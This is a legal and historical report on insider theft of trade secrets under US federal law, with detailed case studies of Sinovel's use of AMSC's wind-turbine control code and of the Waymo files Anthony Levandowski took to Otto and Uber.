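# Insider Theft of Trade Secrets That Stayed in Private Use, and What It Suggests About Stolen AI Assets

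## What is insider theft of a trade secret, and what can happen to the material afterwards?

Insider theft of a trade secret occurs when someone takes valuable confidential information that its owner had given them access to. The insider may be an engineer who copies design files before joining a competitor, or a supplier who photographs a machine while servicing it. Makers of wind turbines, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence have accused insiders of it. In the United States, it can lead to prison, a civil suit, or both.

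After an insider steals a design, it can sit unopened on a laptop, go into a rival's product, pass to a government, or end up on a website where anyone can download it. The owner's loss is very different in each case. If a company's code reaches only one competitor, for example, the company has one competitor to sue and its other rivals learn nothing. Court records are the best evidence of where stolen material went, but judges and juries decide legal questions, which only partly cover what happened to the files.

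### What counts as a trade secret

The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret under federal law as "all forms and types" of business, scientific, technical and engineering information that meet two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Lawyers usually count three elements, as in Buchalter's *Civil Jury Instructions Under the DTSA* (2025): information, value that comes from secrecy, and an effort to keep the secret. A paint company's recipe for a coating that dries in an hour could qualify.

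The recipe is information whether it is in a file, a notebook or a chemist's memory. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, excludes personal skill from trade secrets. A chemist who leaves may take a general talent for mixing paint, but not the recipe. A novel combination of public facts can also be a trade secret, so the recipe may qualify even if every ingredient is in a catalogue.

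Its value comes from secrecy if rivals would need months of trials to arrive at it. If they could read it off the tin, there would be no secret to steal. They may also buy a tin and analyse it, because the statute treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as proper means. (Until 2016 the definition turned on what "the public" could know. Congress replaced those words with a reference to people who could profit from the information, so a recipe familiar to every paint chemist is no secret, however obscure it is to everyone else.)

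For the paint company, reasonable measures might mean a locked file and signed confidentiality agreements, and they need not be perfect. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) describes a case about Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines, in which a fence, a security checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs were enough. The appeals court added that a company need not hide machines from its own employees and suppliers who need them for their work. The list is longer at a technology company. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, describes Google's badge-controlled buildings, its logs of file transfers, and its rule that only staff whose jobs related to the most sensitive files could open them.

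Most of the material in the cases that follow is technical documents, source code or model weights. Technical documents explain how something works or how to make it, but the recipient still has to make it. Source code is the human-readable form of a program, and a recipient can use it to build a working copy or a modified version. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. The statute names designs, programs and codes. It does not name weights, but "all forms and types" of technical information looks broad enough to include them.

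### Who counts as an insider

This report uses "insider", which is not a statutory term, to mean anyone with legitimate access to the material, such as an employee, a contractor or a business partner. Unlike hackers, insiders have lawful access but misuse it. Ding's job, for example, entitled him to see confidential material about Google's data centres, and prosecutors charged him over what he copied out of the company's network. The statute covers contractors and partners as well as staff, because its definition of misappropriation includes using or disclosing a secret that a person learned under a duty to protect it.

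The recipient is the firm, person or state that gets the material from an insider. A recipient who knows the material is stolen commits an offence just by receiving or possessing it.

### The two federal crimes

Both crimes date from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and cover the same conduct. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person may not steal a trade secret, copy or send it without authorization, or knowingly receive or possess a stolen one. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same penalties as the completed act. The two crimes differ in what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's aims.

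For theft of trade secrets (section 1832), the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* gives jurors four elements:

- The defendant intended to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner (the thief will do).
- The secret relates to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce.
- The defendant intended or knew that the offence would injure the owner.
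- The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent, received or possessed the information in one of the forbidden ways.

An individual faces up to ten years in prison on each count and a fine of up to $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater. These penalties can apply even if no foreign state is involved.

In 2012 a federal appeals court held, in the case of the programmer Sergey Aleynikov, that the commerce element as then worded covered only secrets tied to products that someone sold or meant to sell, which excluded code that a firm ran only for itself. Congress rewrote the provision the same year to include products and services "used in" commerce.

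The economic-benefit element leaves another gap, which remains. According to the Justice Department's *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, an archived guide for prosecutors, someone who takes a secret without intending anyone to gain economically cannot be prosecuted under section 1832. An employee who posts a company's code online out of anger may therefore be guilty of another crime, but perhaps not this one. So convictions under section 1832 skew towards theft for profit, and they are a poor source of cases in which insiders publish on principle or out of spite.

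Economic espionage (section 1831) requires that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Prosecutors need not show intent to injure the owner or a link to commerce. The benefit need not be economic. The Congressional Research Service quotes a House report that counts reputational, strategic and tactical benefits. The maximum penalty for an individual is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine on each count, with the same alternative fine of twice the gain or loss.

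A foreign company counts as a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. It is less settled how involved the government must be in the theft itself. The comment to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* recommends that instruction for cases with evidence of intelligence activity sponsored or coordinated by a foreign government. But Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over Ding's case, held that the statute requires no sponsorship or coordination, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors must still prove intent or knowledge. Chhabria threw out Ding's economic espionage convictions in August 2026 for lack of that proof but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

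### The civil claim

Since 2016, owners have also been able to sue for misappropriation in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1836). Misappropriation means disclosing or using a secret without consent, or acquiring it, even without using it, while knowing or having reason to know that it was obtained by improper means. A court can forbid further use and award damages for the owner's loss and the other side's unjust gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have.

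In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order property seized before the defendant knows about the case, to stop a secret from spreading. The Senate committee behind the act expected owners to use this power when a defendant was about to flee the country or give the secret to someone else.

A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the owner in a civil suit only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The two standards can lead to different findings in the same case. Judge Ruben Castillo convicted Hanjuan Jin, who had taken documents from Motorola, of theft but acquitted her of economic espionage for China. At sentencing, where the lower standard applied, he found that she "was willing to betray her naturalized country" (Justice Department, 2012).

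Civil cases can still be difficult despite the lower standard. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against its competitor XP Power because the trial judge had told jurors that XP Power had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. The federal act required Comet to prove that they were not. Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026) also covers a ruling in which the owner lost before trial because it had described its secrets only in broad categories such as pricing and business strategy.

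### Why a guilty verdict can leave use unproved

Neither crime requires the stolen material to be used. Copying a file without authorization is enough, and so is possessing a stolen one, if the person has the required intent. No one has to receive the intended benefit. When lawyers argued over Ding's uploads to a personal cloud account, Chhabria said, "The crime is completed," according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

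In *United States v. Jin*, Judge Richard Posner (2013) upheld Jin's theft conviction and 48-month sentence. Under the interpretation in Crowell & Moring's *Circuit Court Opinion Confirms Broad Scope of Federal Criminal Trade Secrets Statute* (2013), prosecutors can show intent to benefit someone other than the owner without proving any intent to pass the material on. A person can therefore be convicted without proof that they transferred or used the material.

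A prosecutor's argument about why someone took trade secrets is easily mistaken for a finding that the secrets were used. In the case behind the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Donald Olgado*, an employee of the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials downloaded several thousand files to an external drive. The government argued that he did so to replicate one of the company's products for an unauthorized spinoff. The jury convicted him on eleven counts of possessing stolen trade secrets, which establishes that he had the files unlawfully but not that anyone built the product.

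Convictions for attempt or conspiracy establish even less, because prosecutors need not prove that the information was a trade secret, only that the defendant reasonably believed it was. Civil suits tend to reveal more about whether and how the material was used. An owner who seeks the defendant's unjust gains has to show that there were gains, usually by tracing the stolen material to something the defendant sold.

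### Taken, transferred, used, published

Courts can stop at any of several points, so it helps to follow the material through four stages and ask for separate evidence of each.

An insider takes material when they copy or remove it without permission. The usual proof is the company's access logs, which record who opened a file, when, and where it went, but these help only if someone checks them. According to the indictment, Ding's uploads began in May 2022, and Google found that first series only in late December 2023, when it searched back through his network activity.

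Transfer means passing the material to a recipient. The evidence is mostly messages, such as emails with attachments and chats about terms, sometimes with matching payments. In one such case, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and its neighbours, upheld Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. He had covertly sent turbine secrets to himself and to a co-conspirator in China. Prosecutors can charge possessing the material and transferring it separately, as they did with Walter Liew and his company over DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide. Judge Owens reviewed their convictions in *United States v. Liew*. Onward transfer occurs when a recipient passes the material to another party, still without making it public.

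Use means putting the material to work, and it is private as long as the insider or recipient doesn't make the material available to the public. With software, the best proof of use is code comparison. An expert looks for details that independent programmers would be unlikely to share, such as the same misspelt comment or the same bug in the same place. The owner needs the other side's code to do this, and often gets it only through a court order or a search. Use of documents leaves less evidence, because an engineer can read a design and rebuild it without copying a line.

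Publication means making the material available to anyone who looks for it, for example by posting it online. A public copy proves that the material was published, but it is much harder to show that it never was, because a search covers only the places that somebody thought to check, and a file can surface years later. "No publication is known" is therefore a weaker claim than "it was never published". Even a conviction does not establish the stronger claim. According to the Ninth Circuit's instruction on the definition of a trade secret, the government need not "prove a negative" by showing that no one ever disclosed the secret.

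The stages need not come in order. An insider can publish a file an hour after copying it, without using or selling it first.

### Where the material can end up

The possible outcomes are these, and one theft can have several of them:

- The insider keeps the material and never uses it, whether by choice or because investigators arrive first.
- The insider's own firm uses it, typically a start-up founded for the purpose.
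- A rival company uses it, often after hiring or paying the insider.
- A broker buys it in order to sell it on.
- A state receives it. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, gave technological information to China, as Judge Susan Graber recounted in the opinion on his appeal.
- Somebody publishes it, which can end its legal protection as a secret.

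## What did Sinovel do with AMSC's wind-turbine code?

Sinovel Wind Group, a turbine maker in Beijing, recruited an engineer at its supplier AMSC, a Massachusetts company formerly called American Superconductor, to take AMSC's control software and adapt it to new Chinese grid rules. Sinovel then ran the software in its own turbines. FBI agents climbed four working turbines and copied the code inside, and a federal jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The case therefore has direct evidence of use, which many trade-secret prosecutions lack.

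### What the software did and why Sinovel wanted a new version

AMSC supplied the electronics and programs that control a turbine, and Sinovel built the rest. The electronics include a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer at the base of the tower that adjusts settings such as the angle of the blades. They also include the PM3000, a power converter in the housing at the top that turns the generator's output into electricity the grid can take. Josh Mayers, the FBI agent who ran the investigation, told the Center for Anti-Counterfeiting and Product Protection (2021) that the two exchange messages within milliseconds.

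Grid voltage can dip briefly, for example when a tree falls on a power line, and a turbine without protection disconnects itself when this happens. If every turbine on a wind farm disconnects at once, the grid loses their power when its voltage is already low, and the fault can spread. Low-voltage ride-through (LVRT) software keeps turbines connected until the voltage recovers. In April 2011, 1,346 turbines in China shut down suddenly and disrupted the grid in two provinces, according to the Bloomberg investigation *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012). LVRT software would have prevented the shutdown.

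Chinese regulators were proposing to make wind farms add LVRT to their existing turbines. All of Sinovel's 1.5-megawatt turbines ran on AMSC electronics, so Sinovel would have to get the upgrade from AMSC.

By then Sinovel's contracts with AMSC had become a bad deal. The price of a 1.5-megawatt turbine in China had fallen by about 40%, but Sinovel had agreed to steady prices for AMSC's parts, and their share of a turbine's cost rose from about 12% in 2008 to 18% in 2011. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million in March 2011 for past deliveries and had contracted to buy over $700 million more. It also had $1.7 billion of unsold stock at the end of 2010. Sinovel might have cut its orders anyway, but with AMSC's source code it could stop buying and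 still get the upgrade.

### Why a copy of the running program was not enough

The source code for a turbine might include a variable called "grid_voltage" and a comment explaining why the turbine disconnects below a certain voltage. A compiler translates this into object code, the machine instructions that the controller runs. The translation removes the comments and usually most of the names.

Someone with only the object code can copy it to another controller and run it. Changing it is much harder, because they have to work out from machine instructions which number sets the disconnection level and what else depends on it. Sinovel wanted to add a function to the program, so it needed the source code.

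Sinovel seems to have first tried to manage without the stolen code. Mayers said that AMSC engineers visiting the Gobi Desert in 2010 found a Sinovel turbine running altered software. They suspected Sinovel, but AMSC did not want to offend its largest customer, so it kept the relationship and added encryption and a time limit that would shut the software off. AMSC's chief executive, Daniel McGahn, told CBS News' *The Great Brain Robbery* (2016) that he believed Sinovel had tried to reverse-engineer the product and that an encrypted protocol had stopped it. Riley and Vance report that Sinovel's engineers decrypted one version they obtained in 2010. Both accounts can be true, since running a decrypted copy is much easier than rewriting it.

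Compilation also lets a company sell products built on stolen source code without revealing that code, because the company ships only the object code. Sinovel's buyers got machine instructions on a controller inside a tower, while the source stayed on computers in Beijing. A determined buyer could extract the instructions and reconstruct a rough version of the program, but they could do the same with a turbine running legitimate AMSC software. Sinovel's sales therefore exposed little more to outsiders than AMSC's own sales had.

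### How Sinovel got the source code

Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer, headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, AMSC Windtec, in Klagenfurt. He had spent long periods servicing Sinovel's turbines in China and wanted to keep doing that work. According to Mayers, he resented the company's plan to bring him back to Austria as a manager.

To guard against theft, AMSC kept the source code for its control system on a server in Klagenfurt with no internet connection, and it built the most sensitive components in the United States. Only a few employees, including Karabasevic, could open the code.

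Karabasevic and Sinovel began planning in the autumn of 2010, Mayers said. Prosecutors named two Sinovel employees as his recruiters: Su Liying, deputy director of research and development, and Zhao Haichun, a technology manager. In December Karabasevic sent Sinovel his AMSC contract to review, and by January 2011 Sinovel was looking for a flat for him in Beijing. It offered him a six-year contract worth $1.7 million, about double his salary. According to CleanTechies' *Wind Turbine Case Not So Civil*, the indictment said the contract made it look as if he would work for a time for a different company, a turbine-blade maker. Investigators later found a copy with the signature of Sinovel's president, Han Junliang, in a locked closet in the Beijing flat.

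McGahn compared Sinovel's requests in the messages to a grocery list. In one reply Karabasevic promised to send "the full code of course".

On 7 March 2011 he downloaded the PM3000 source code from an AMSC computer in Middleton, Wisconsin, to one in Klagenfurt. Prosecutors in Wisconsin could bring the case because the AMSC computer was there. The indictment alleged that he copied the PLC source code as well. He resigned the same month but had about three months of leave to use up. Mayers said that he told colleagues he was going travelling and misled the personnel department to keep his access to the company's systems.

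Sinovel instead put him in a flat in Beijing with a test bench that linked a PLC to a power module as in a real turbine, so he could try out changes without climbing a tower. He told Austrian police in his confession that he worked on the code for five days from 10 May, then travelled to a wind farm with three Sinovel employees to test it in working turbines. According to the indictment, he emailed the modified software to one of the Sinovel employees, and Sinovel ran a successful voltage-sag test, which checks that a turbine stays connected when the voltage drops. A Sinovel employee told him over Skype that the success was "all because of you".

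The software was ready by June. Sinovel had paid Karabasevic only $20,000 and never gave him the promised job, according to PiMagazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets*.

### How AMSC found out

On 31 March 2011 Sinovel turned away a truckload of AMSC components worth $70 million. AMSC did not know why, and Karabasevic had not yet begun the work in Beijing that he later confessed to.

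Riley and Vance used interviews and court documents to reconstruct what happened next. In June, three AMSC technicians climbed a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert on which AMSC had been testing a new version of its software. The software should have stopped the turbine when the test period ended several weeks earlier, but the blades were still turning. The technicians could not find the fault, so they copied the software and sent it to engineers in Klagenfurt, who concluded that the turbine was running a stolen version of AMSC's program and that Sinovel had the source code. McGahn heard the news by phone on 15 June.

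AMSC's investigators narrowed the suspects to three people at the Klagenfurt office. Log files showed that someone had loaded the altered code onto the turbine on 2 June and 10 June, and of the three, only Karabasevic was in China at the time. He had been reading his company email from computers that the investigators traced to Sinovel's offices and wind sites. He had tried to wipe his company laptop, but specialists recovered hundreds of messages between him and three Sinovel employees, including an email in which he sent AMSC's source code.

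Austrian police arrested the AMSC employee in Klagenfurt on 1 July, according to Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel*. AMSC might have taken much longer to notice the theft if Sinovel had not put the code on a turbine that AMSC was using for its own test.

### The turbines in Massachusetts

Sinovel also exported the software to the United States in four 1.5-megawatt turbines that it supplied to Massachusetts, one in Charlestown, one in Scituate and two in Fairhaven. In *China's Sinovel Indicted in the United States for Stealing AMSC Trade Secrets*, Shepard (2013) reported McGahn's complaint that the turbines stood less than 40 miles from AMSC's headquarters. The owners thought they had bought licensed AMSC software. When the FBI approached them in 2012, they agreed to let agents search the turbines.

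The agents had to keep Sinovel from noticing, because its engineers could connect to the turbines remotely and replace the software. Mayers said his team practised climbing the towers and told Sinovel, through third parties, that the turbines would be offline for a grid inspection. They went up in the middle of the night and copied the software from the power module at the top.

They then compared it with AMSC's licensed version, the files Karabasevic had taken, and evidence from the Beijing flat of the changes he had made. The turbines were running his modified version. They needed those other copies for the comparison because object code alone does not show where it came from.

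### Convictions, denials and losses

Karabasevic pleaded guilty in Austria. In September 2011 the court sentenced him to one year in jail and two years' probation, according to Riley and Vance. Mayers remembered the sentence as nine months, with Karabasevic free to work during the day and in custody at night.

A grand jury in Wisconsin indicted Sinovel, Su, Zhao and Karabasevic in June 2013. The charges included theft of trade secrets but not economic espionage, although the Chinese government owned 18% of Sinovel. The three individuals were outside the United States, and only the company went on trial. Sinovel first argued that prosecutors could not serve the summons on it through its American subsidiary. Chief Judge Wood (2015), in *Sinovel Wind Grp. Co., Ltd v. Crabb*, refused to rule on that argument before trial. She also rejected Sinovel's claim that China's minority stake entitled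 the company to special treatment.

At trial Sinovel argued that it had ended the relationship because AMSC had not fulfilled its contract, according to GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018). It also said there was no evidence that Karabasevic had taken the code without authorization, and that AMSC had failed to protect it adequately. If the jury had accepted the last point, the code would not have counted as a trade secret. After 11 days the jury convicted Sinovel on 24 January 2018 of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. Sinovel responded that it would use legal means to defend its rights, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2018).

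Sinovel did better in China. WBUR (2012) reported that AMSC had brought four legal actions there, seeking more than $1.2 billion in total, and that by April 2012 two courts in Hainan province had ruled against it in the smallest. Beijing police declined to open a criminal investigation. Sinovel countersued for $207 million, blaming the quality of AMSC's components. In 2015 it told the American appeals court that it had won a "complete victory" in Chinese courts. Wood did not endorse that description in the opinion, and two cases were still open in Beijing courts in 2018.

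In July 2018 Judge James Peterson found that the theft had cost AMSC more than $550 million. He fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the statutory maximum, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. He also put the company on probation until it paid restitution, for up to a year. The two companies had settled on $57.5 million in restitution, about a tenth of the loss he found. Sinovel owed another $850,000 to other victims, whom Mayers identified as the operators of the Massachusetts turbines.

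The trial evidence showed that AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Its quarterly revenue fell from more than $100 million to $9 million after Sinovel stopped buying. Much of the damage came before anyone at AMSC knew about the theft. In April 2011, AMSC announced that Sinovel, which provided more than two-thirds of its revenue, had stopped accepting shipments, and its shares fell 40% in one day as investors reacted to the loss of that customer. The theft of a secret can therefore seriously harm its owner even if only one company obtains it, when that company was the main customer for it.

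### The licence to keep using the code

The settlement also let Sinovel keep using AMSC's software. AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes the full agreement. AMSC charged no separate fee for the licence as long as Sinovel paid the $57.5 million on time. Sinovel could not sublicense the software and could use it only in its doubly fed turbines, a common design that Sinovel's 1.5, 3 and 5-megawatt models share.

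Under the licence, Sinovel may use, copy, modify and update three versions of the PLC software, in both source and object code. One of them is C12 1.4.3. According to Greentech Media, Karabasevic had given Sinovel an upgraded version of that program. The licence covers only one version of the PM3000 software, in object code only, so Sinovel may run and copy it but has no permission to work from its source code. The companies' release of claims covered the whole dispute except matters related to the PM3000 source code. It is unclear whether the licensed PM3000 version is the one Karabasevic modified.

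The licence would have ended automatically if Sinovel had missed its second payment. In December, AMSC (2018) announced that it had received the payment. Much of Sinovel's use of the stolen code therefore became licensed about seven years after the theft, and Sinovel never had to remove the PLC software from its turbines.

### How far the code spread

The American verdict and Karabasevic's guilty plea in Austria establish that he took the code and passed it to Sinovel. Sinovel's use of the code is also well established, but the only firm count is the four turbines in Massachusetts. In a copyright case in Beijing, AMSC said it had evidence that the stolen code was in more than 1,000 Sinovel turbines by July 2011. That number is plausible, because Sinovel had thousands of turbines to upgrade and was in a hurry, but it is AMSC's own claim, and no court is known to have confirmed it.

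*Top Ten Cases of Chinese IP Theft*, an article by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, cites a much larger estimate, which it attributes to AMSC, that 20% of the wind turbines in China run AMSC's software illegally. This estimate is even weaker, because the article gives no method for it and wrongly reports that three individuals were convicted alongside Sinovel.

The software may also have reached a second company. In July 2011 AMSC's investigators opened another Sinovel turbine and found that someone had replaced its AMSC power converter with a nearly identical one made by Dalian Guotong Electric, which Han chaired and Sinovel owned 20% of. The converter was running the version of AMSC's software that Sinovel had decrypted in 2010. This suggests that Sinovel passed the software to an affiliate, although Sinovel could have loaded it onto the converter itself. It does not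 show that Guotong received the source code that Karabasevic took.

No publication of the source code is known. In the 2018 licence, both companies agreed that AMSC's source and object code were still trade secrets, and Sinovel promised not to disclose them to any third party without AMSC's written consent. AMSC would have had little reason to ask for that promise if it knew the code was already online. This is good evidence that neither company knew of a public copy in 2018, but one could have existed without their knowledge.

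## What became of the Waymo files that Anthony Levandowski took?

Anthony Levandowski, who led a sensor team at Google's self-driving car project (later Waymo), copied about 14,000 of the project's files in December 2015. He left to found a company called Otto and sold it to Uber within months. He later pleaded guilty to stealing one document. Uber denied ever having held or used the files, and it settled with Waymo before a jury could decide the case. There is no doubt that Levandowski took the files, but the evidence that they were used is much weaker than it was against Sinovel.

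Three questions are easy to confuse: whether Levandowski took the files, whether they reached Uber, and whether Uber's technology used them. KQED corrected a story that had referred to secrets being sold to Uber. Engadget corrected *Uber may have to pay Waymo or redesign its self-driving software* (2019) because the article had linked a finding about Uber's software to Levandowski's case.

### How he took the files

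Levandowski's team built lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and measures the reflections to work out the size, shape and distance of nearby objects. Google had designed its own lidar instead of buying it, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2019) describes this as a key difference between Google and its competitors.

Levandowski began talking to Uber around May 2015. That summer he told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that Uber would be interested in buying the lidar team. On 11 December he downloaded the 14,000 files from SVN, a password-protected server where hardware engineers kept circuit-board drawings and schematics. The files totaled 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes from the lidar folders. As a senior manager, he had no regular use for the server. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *United States'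 Sentencing Memorandum* (2020), he had asked for a password and downloaded the necessary software about a week earlier, and he used the server only once.

Three days later he moved the files to his personal laptop, and on 18 December he wiped his work laptop. He met Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, on 20 December to discuss the acquisition. In early January he told Droz that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at his new company, and he downloaded several more documents from Google Drive. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. By 22 February Uber and Otto had signed a draft term sheet that tied payouts to lidar milestones. Uber completed the purchase in August for about $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving programme.

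Nobody seriously disputes that Levandowski copied the files. His lawyer told reporters that he did so as an authorised employee, which is an argument about whether the copying was a crime. Uber's next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said "it sure looked like" Levandowski took Google's information (Newcomer and Chang, 2019). His motive was more contested. In a June 2017 court filing, Uber suggested that he took the files to secure a $120 million bonus he expected from Waymo, but did not explain how they would have helped (Fortune, 2017).

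### How Waymo came to suspect Uber's lidar

Waymo grew suspicious in the summer of 2016, when several employees left abruptly to join Levandowski. Around October, a Google forensics engineer found company records showing his downloads, along with eight documents that two other departing employees had exported. Waymo now had evidence that files had been taken but no evidence that anyone had used them, and it did not yet sue.

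On 13 December 2016 Gorilla Circuits, which made lidar components for Waymo, mistakenly emailed a Waymo employee drawings of a circuit board for Uber, with the subject line "OTTO FILES". Waymo thought the board closely resembled the one in its current lidar, the GBr3. It then requested public records from Nevada officials and obtained a document in which Otto said it had developed a custom 64-laser lidar in-house. Waymo sued Uber two weeks later, on 23 February 2017.

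Waymo drew some wrong conclusions from these clues. Its expert witness predicted from the drawings and the Nevada document that Uber's lidar sent and received light through a single lens, as Waymo's patents described. Waymo's side then inspected Fuji, the lidar Uber was developing at the time, and found no such lens. The Nevada document apparently described an earlier project, Spider, which Uber had abandoned in October 2016 without building a working prototype. But the inspection also produced better evidence than the clues that led to it.

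### Whether the files reached Uber

Uber said that Waymo's files had never reached its servers. Keyword searches early in the lawsuit found none there, and Uber later said that 60 hours of inspecting its premises, source code, documents and computers had found no Google material.

Failing to find the Waymo files on Uber's servers proves little if Levandowski kept them on his own devices and read them at home. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made this point in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017). Uber's lawyers had admitted that nothing prevented Levandowski from consulting the files while he worked for Uber. Levandowski refused to answer most questions, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination.

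The most detailed evidence comes from a due-diligence investigation before Uber bought Otto. In March 2016, lawyers for the two companies hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg to find out what Levandowski and four colleagues had kept from Google. The firm copied 53 devices and online accounts. Its *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016) lists about 50,000 Google work emails on Levandowski's personal laptop, as well as 347 files, many of them about the self-driving project, that he had opened between September 2015 and March 2016. A note on his phone from September 2015 included the phrases "doing business for Uber" and "how can it not have Google IP in it".

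The investigators found no evidence that he had transferred Google's data to Otto or anyone else. They had checked which external drives his computers had connected to and whether he had moved files to online storage, so this finding carries some weight. But it has three large gaps:

- Levandowski and his colleagues had been deleting messages as they went. On 1 March he sent a text about remembering to "delete the iMessages every night".
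- The five employees' devices held about 177,000 source-code files, nearly all of them belonging to one of Levandowski's colleagues. The investigators could not tell which, if any, were Google's, and did not review them further.
- The report is dated 5 August 2016, so it says nothing about what Levandowski did once he was running Uber's programme.

When the report became public in October 2017, BuzzFeed News' *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public* included both companies' responses. Waymo said the report showed that Uber had known about Levandowski's files before buying his company. Uber said it had commissioned the investigation to keep Google's material out of Uber. Both can be true, because Uber could know that Levandowski had the files without having them itself, and it may have preferred not to look at them.

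### The discs he said he destroyed

Levandowski told the investigators that in March 2016 he found five discs in a storage unit in his closet. They held source code, design files and other confidential material from Google's cars. He said he told Uber about them at a meeting, which Uber's lawyers dated to 11 March. By his account, one Uber executive told him to preserve the discs, while Kalanick wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Uber later told the court that Kalanick had said emphatically that the company did not want any such information.

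Levandowski said he then took the discs to a shredding company in Oakland, watched the staff shred them, paid cash and got no receipt. The investigators visited the company, where nobody recognised his photograph. Its manager found a cash receipt for destroying five discs, but it was dated 14 March and the signature was illegible. Levandowski may well have destroyed the discs, but the investigators could not confirm it.

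Even if he did, that does not account for the 14,000 files. Levandowski said he had last used the material on the discs by January 2015, almost a year before the download. But the storage unit appears to have been backing up his laptop, and he had connected it as recently as 8 March 2016, so the discs could have held newer files. According to the laptop's logs, he put about 24,000 files from a folder named "chauffeur-svn" in the trash on 14 December 2015, the day he moved the SVN files onto the laptop. Stroz Friedberg thought this could have been a good-faith attempt to remove Google's material before he left. He could still have kept another copy.

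Alsup ruled before Waymo had obtained the report. He inferred that Levandowski still had the files, because nothing showed that Levandowski had returned them or given them up. In 2020, prosecutors said he had never returned any. It is unclear where the copies went or whether any survive.

### Whether Uber's lidar used them

The inspection of Fuji found two features that matched Waymo's GBr3. The first was a precise figure for how the laser diodes sat on the circuit board, which is blacked out in the public version of Alsup's order. Waymo said it had arrived at the figure through months of trial and error. An Uber engineer testified that the number had no special importance and "was easy to type", but Alsup did not find this credible. The second was an arrangement of circuit boards and diodes. Uber had split it up to fit a different overall design, but no other lidar in evidence used the same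 arrangement.

Alsup concluded that "at least some information from those files, if not the files themselves" had seeped into Uber's lidar work. This is the strongest judicial finding that Uber used Waymo's secrets, but it was preliminary. At that stage Waymo only had to show that its claims raised serious questions, a lower standard than at trial, and Alsup noted that further evidence might disprove its case.

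The matches are also better evidence that information reached Uber than that the files did. Several former Waymo engineers had joined Otto, and an engineer who had spent years on Waymo's lidar might remember a measurement. This distinction matters for what became of the files, though it might not have helped Uber in court, because using a remembered trade secret can still be misappropriation.

Alsup found that few of the 121 trade secrets Waymo listed had been traced into Uber's technology, and that some were not secrets. The first on the list covered the spacing of lasers behind a lens. He called it "Optics 101", because it follows from the familiar fact that distant objects look smaller. He also found Waymo's patent claims too weak to support an order against Uber.

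He was just as critical of Uber's claim that it had developed its lidar independently. Uber's account barely mentioned Levandowski's work, although Uber had bought his company for hundreds of millions of dollars and hired him to lead the programme.

### What the injunction stopped

Alsup issued the injunction on 11 May 2017, and the court made it public four days later. It required Uber to:

- do everything in its power to make Levandowski return the files by 31 May, and stop anyone at the company from using them;
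- remove him from all lidar work and prevent him from discussing lidar with its staff or suppliers;
- identify under oath everyone who had seen or heard any part of the material;
- list every communication in which he had mentioned lidar to its staff, suppliers or consultants;
- let Waymo's lawyers and an expert inspect its continuing lidar work.

The court also appointed a monitor to check that Uber complied. Alsup wanted these precautions because later misuse "might be virtually untraceable". If Levandowski solved a problem with the help of Waymo's files, Uber could attribute the solution to his brilliance.

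The order did not stop Uber from developing Fuji or from using the two matching features. Alsup thought such a ban would be out of proportion to what Waymo had shown so far, and he counted Waymo's exaggerated claims against it. Uber welcomed the ruling because it could keep building its lidar, according to Fortune's *Alphabet's Waymo Takes the Lead Against Uber in Federal Court* (2017).

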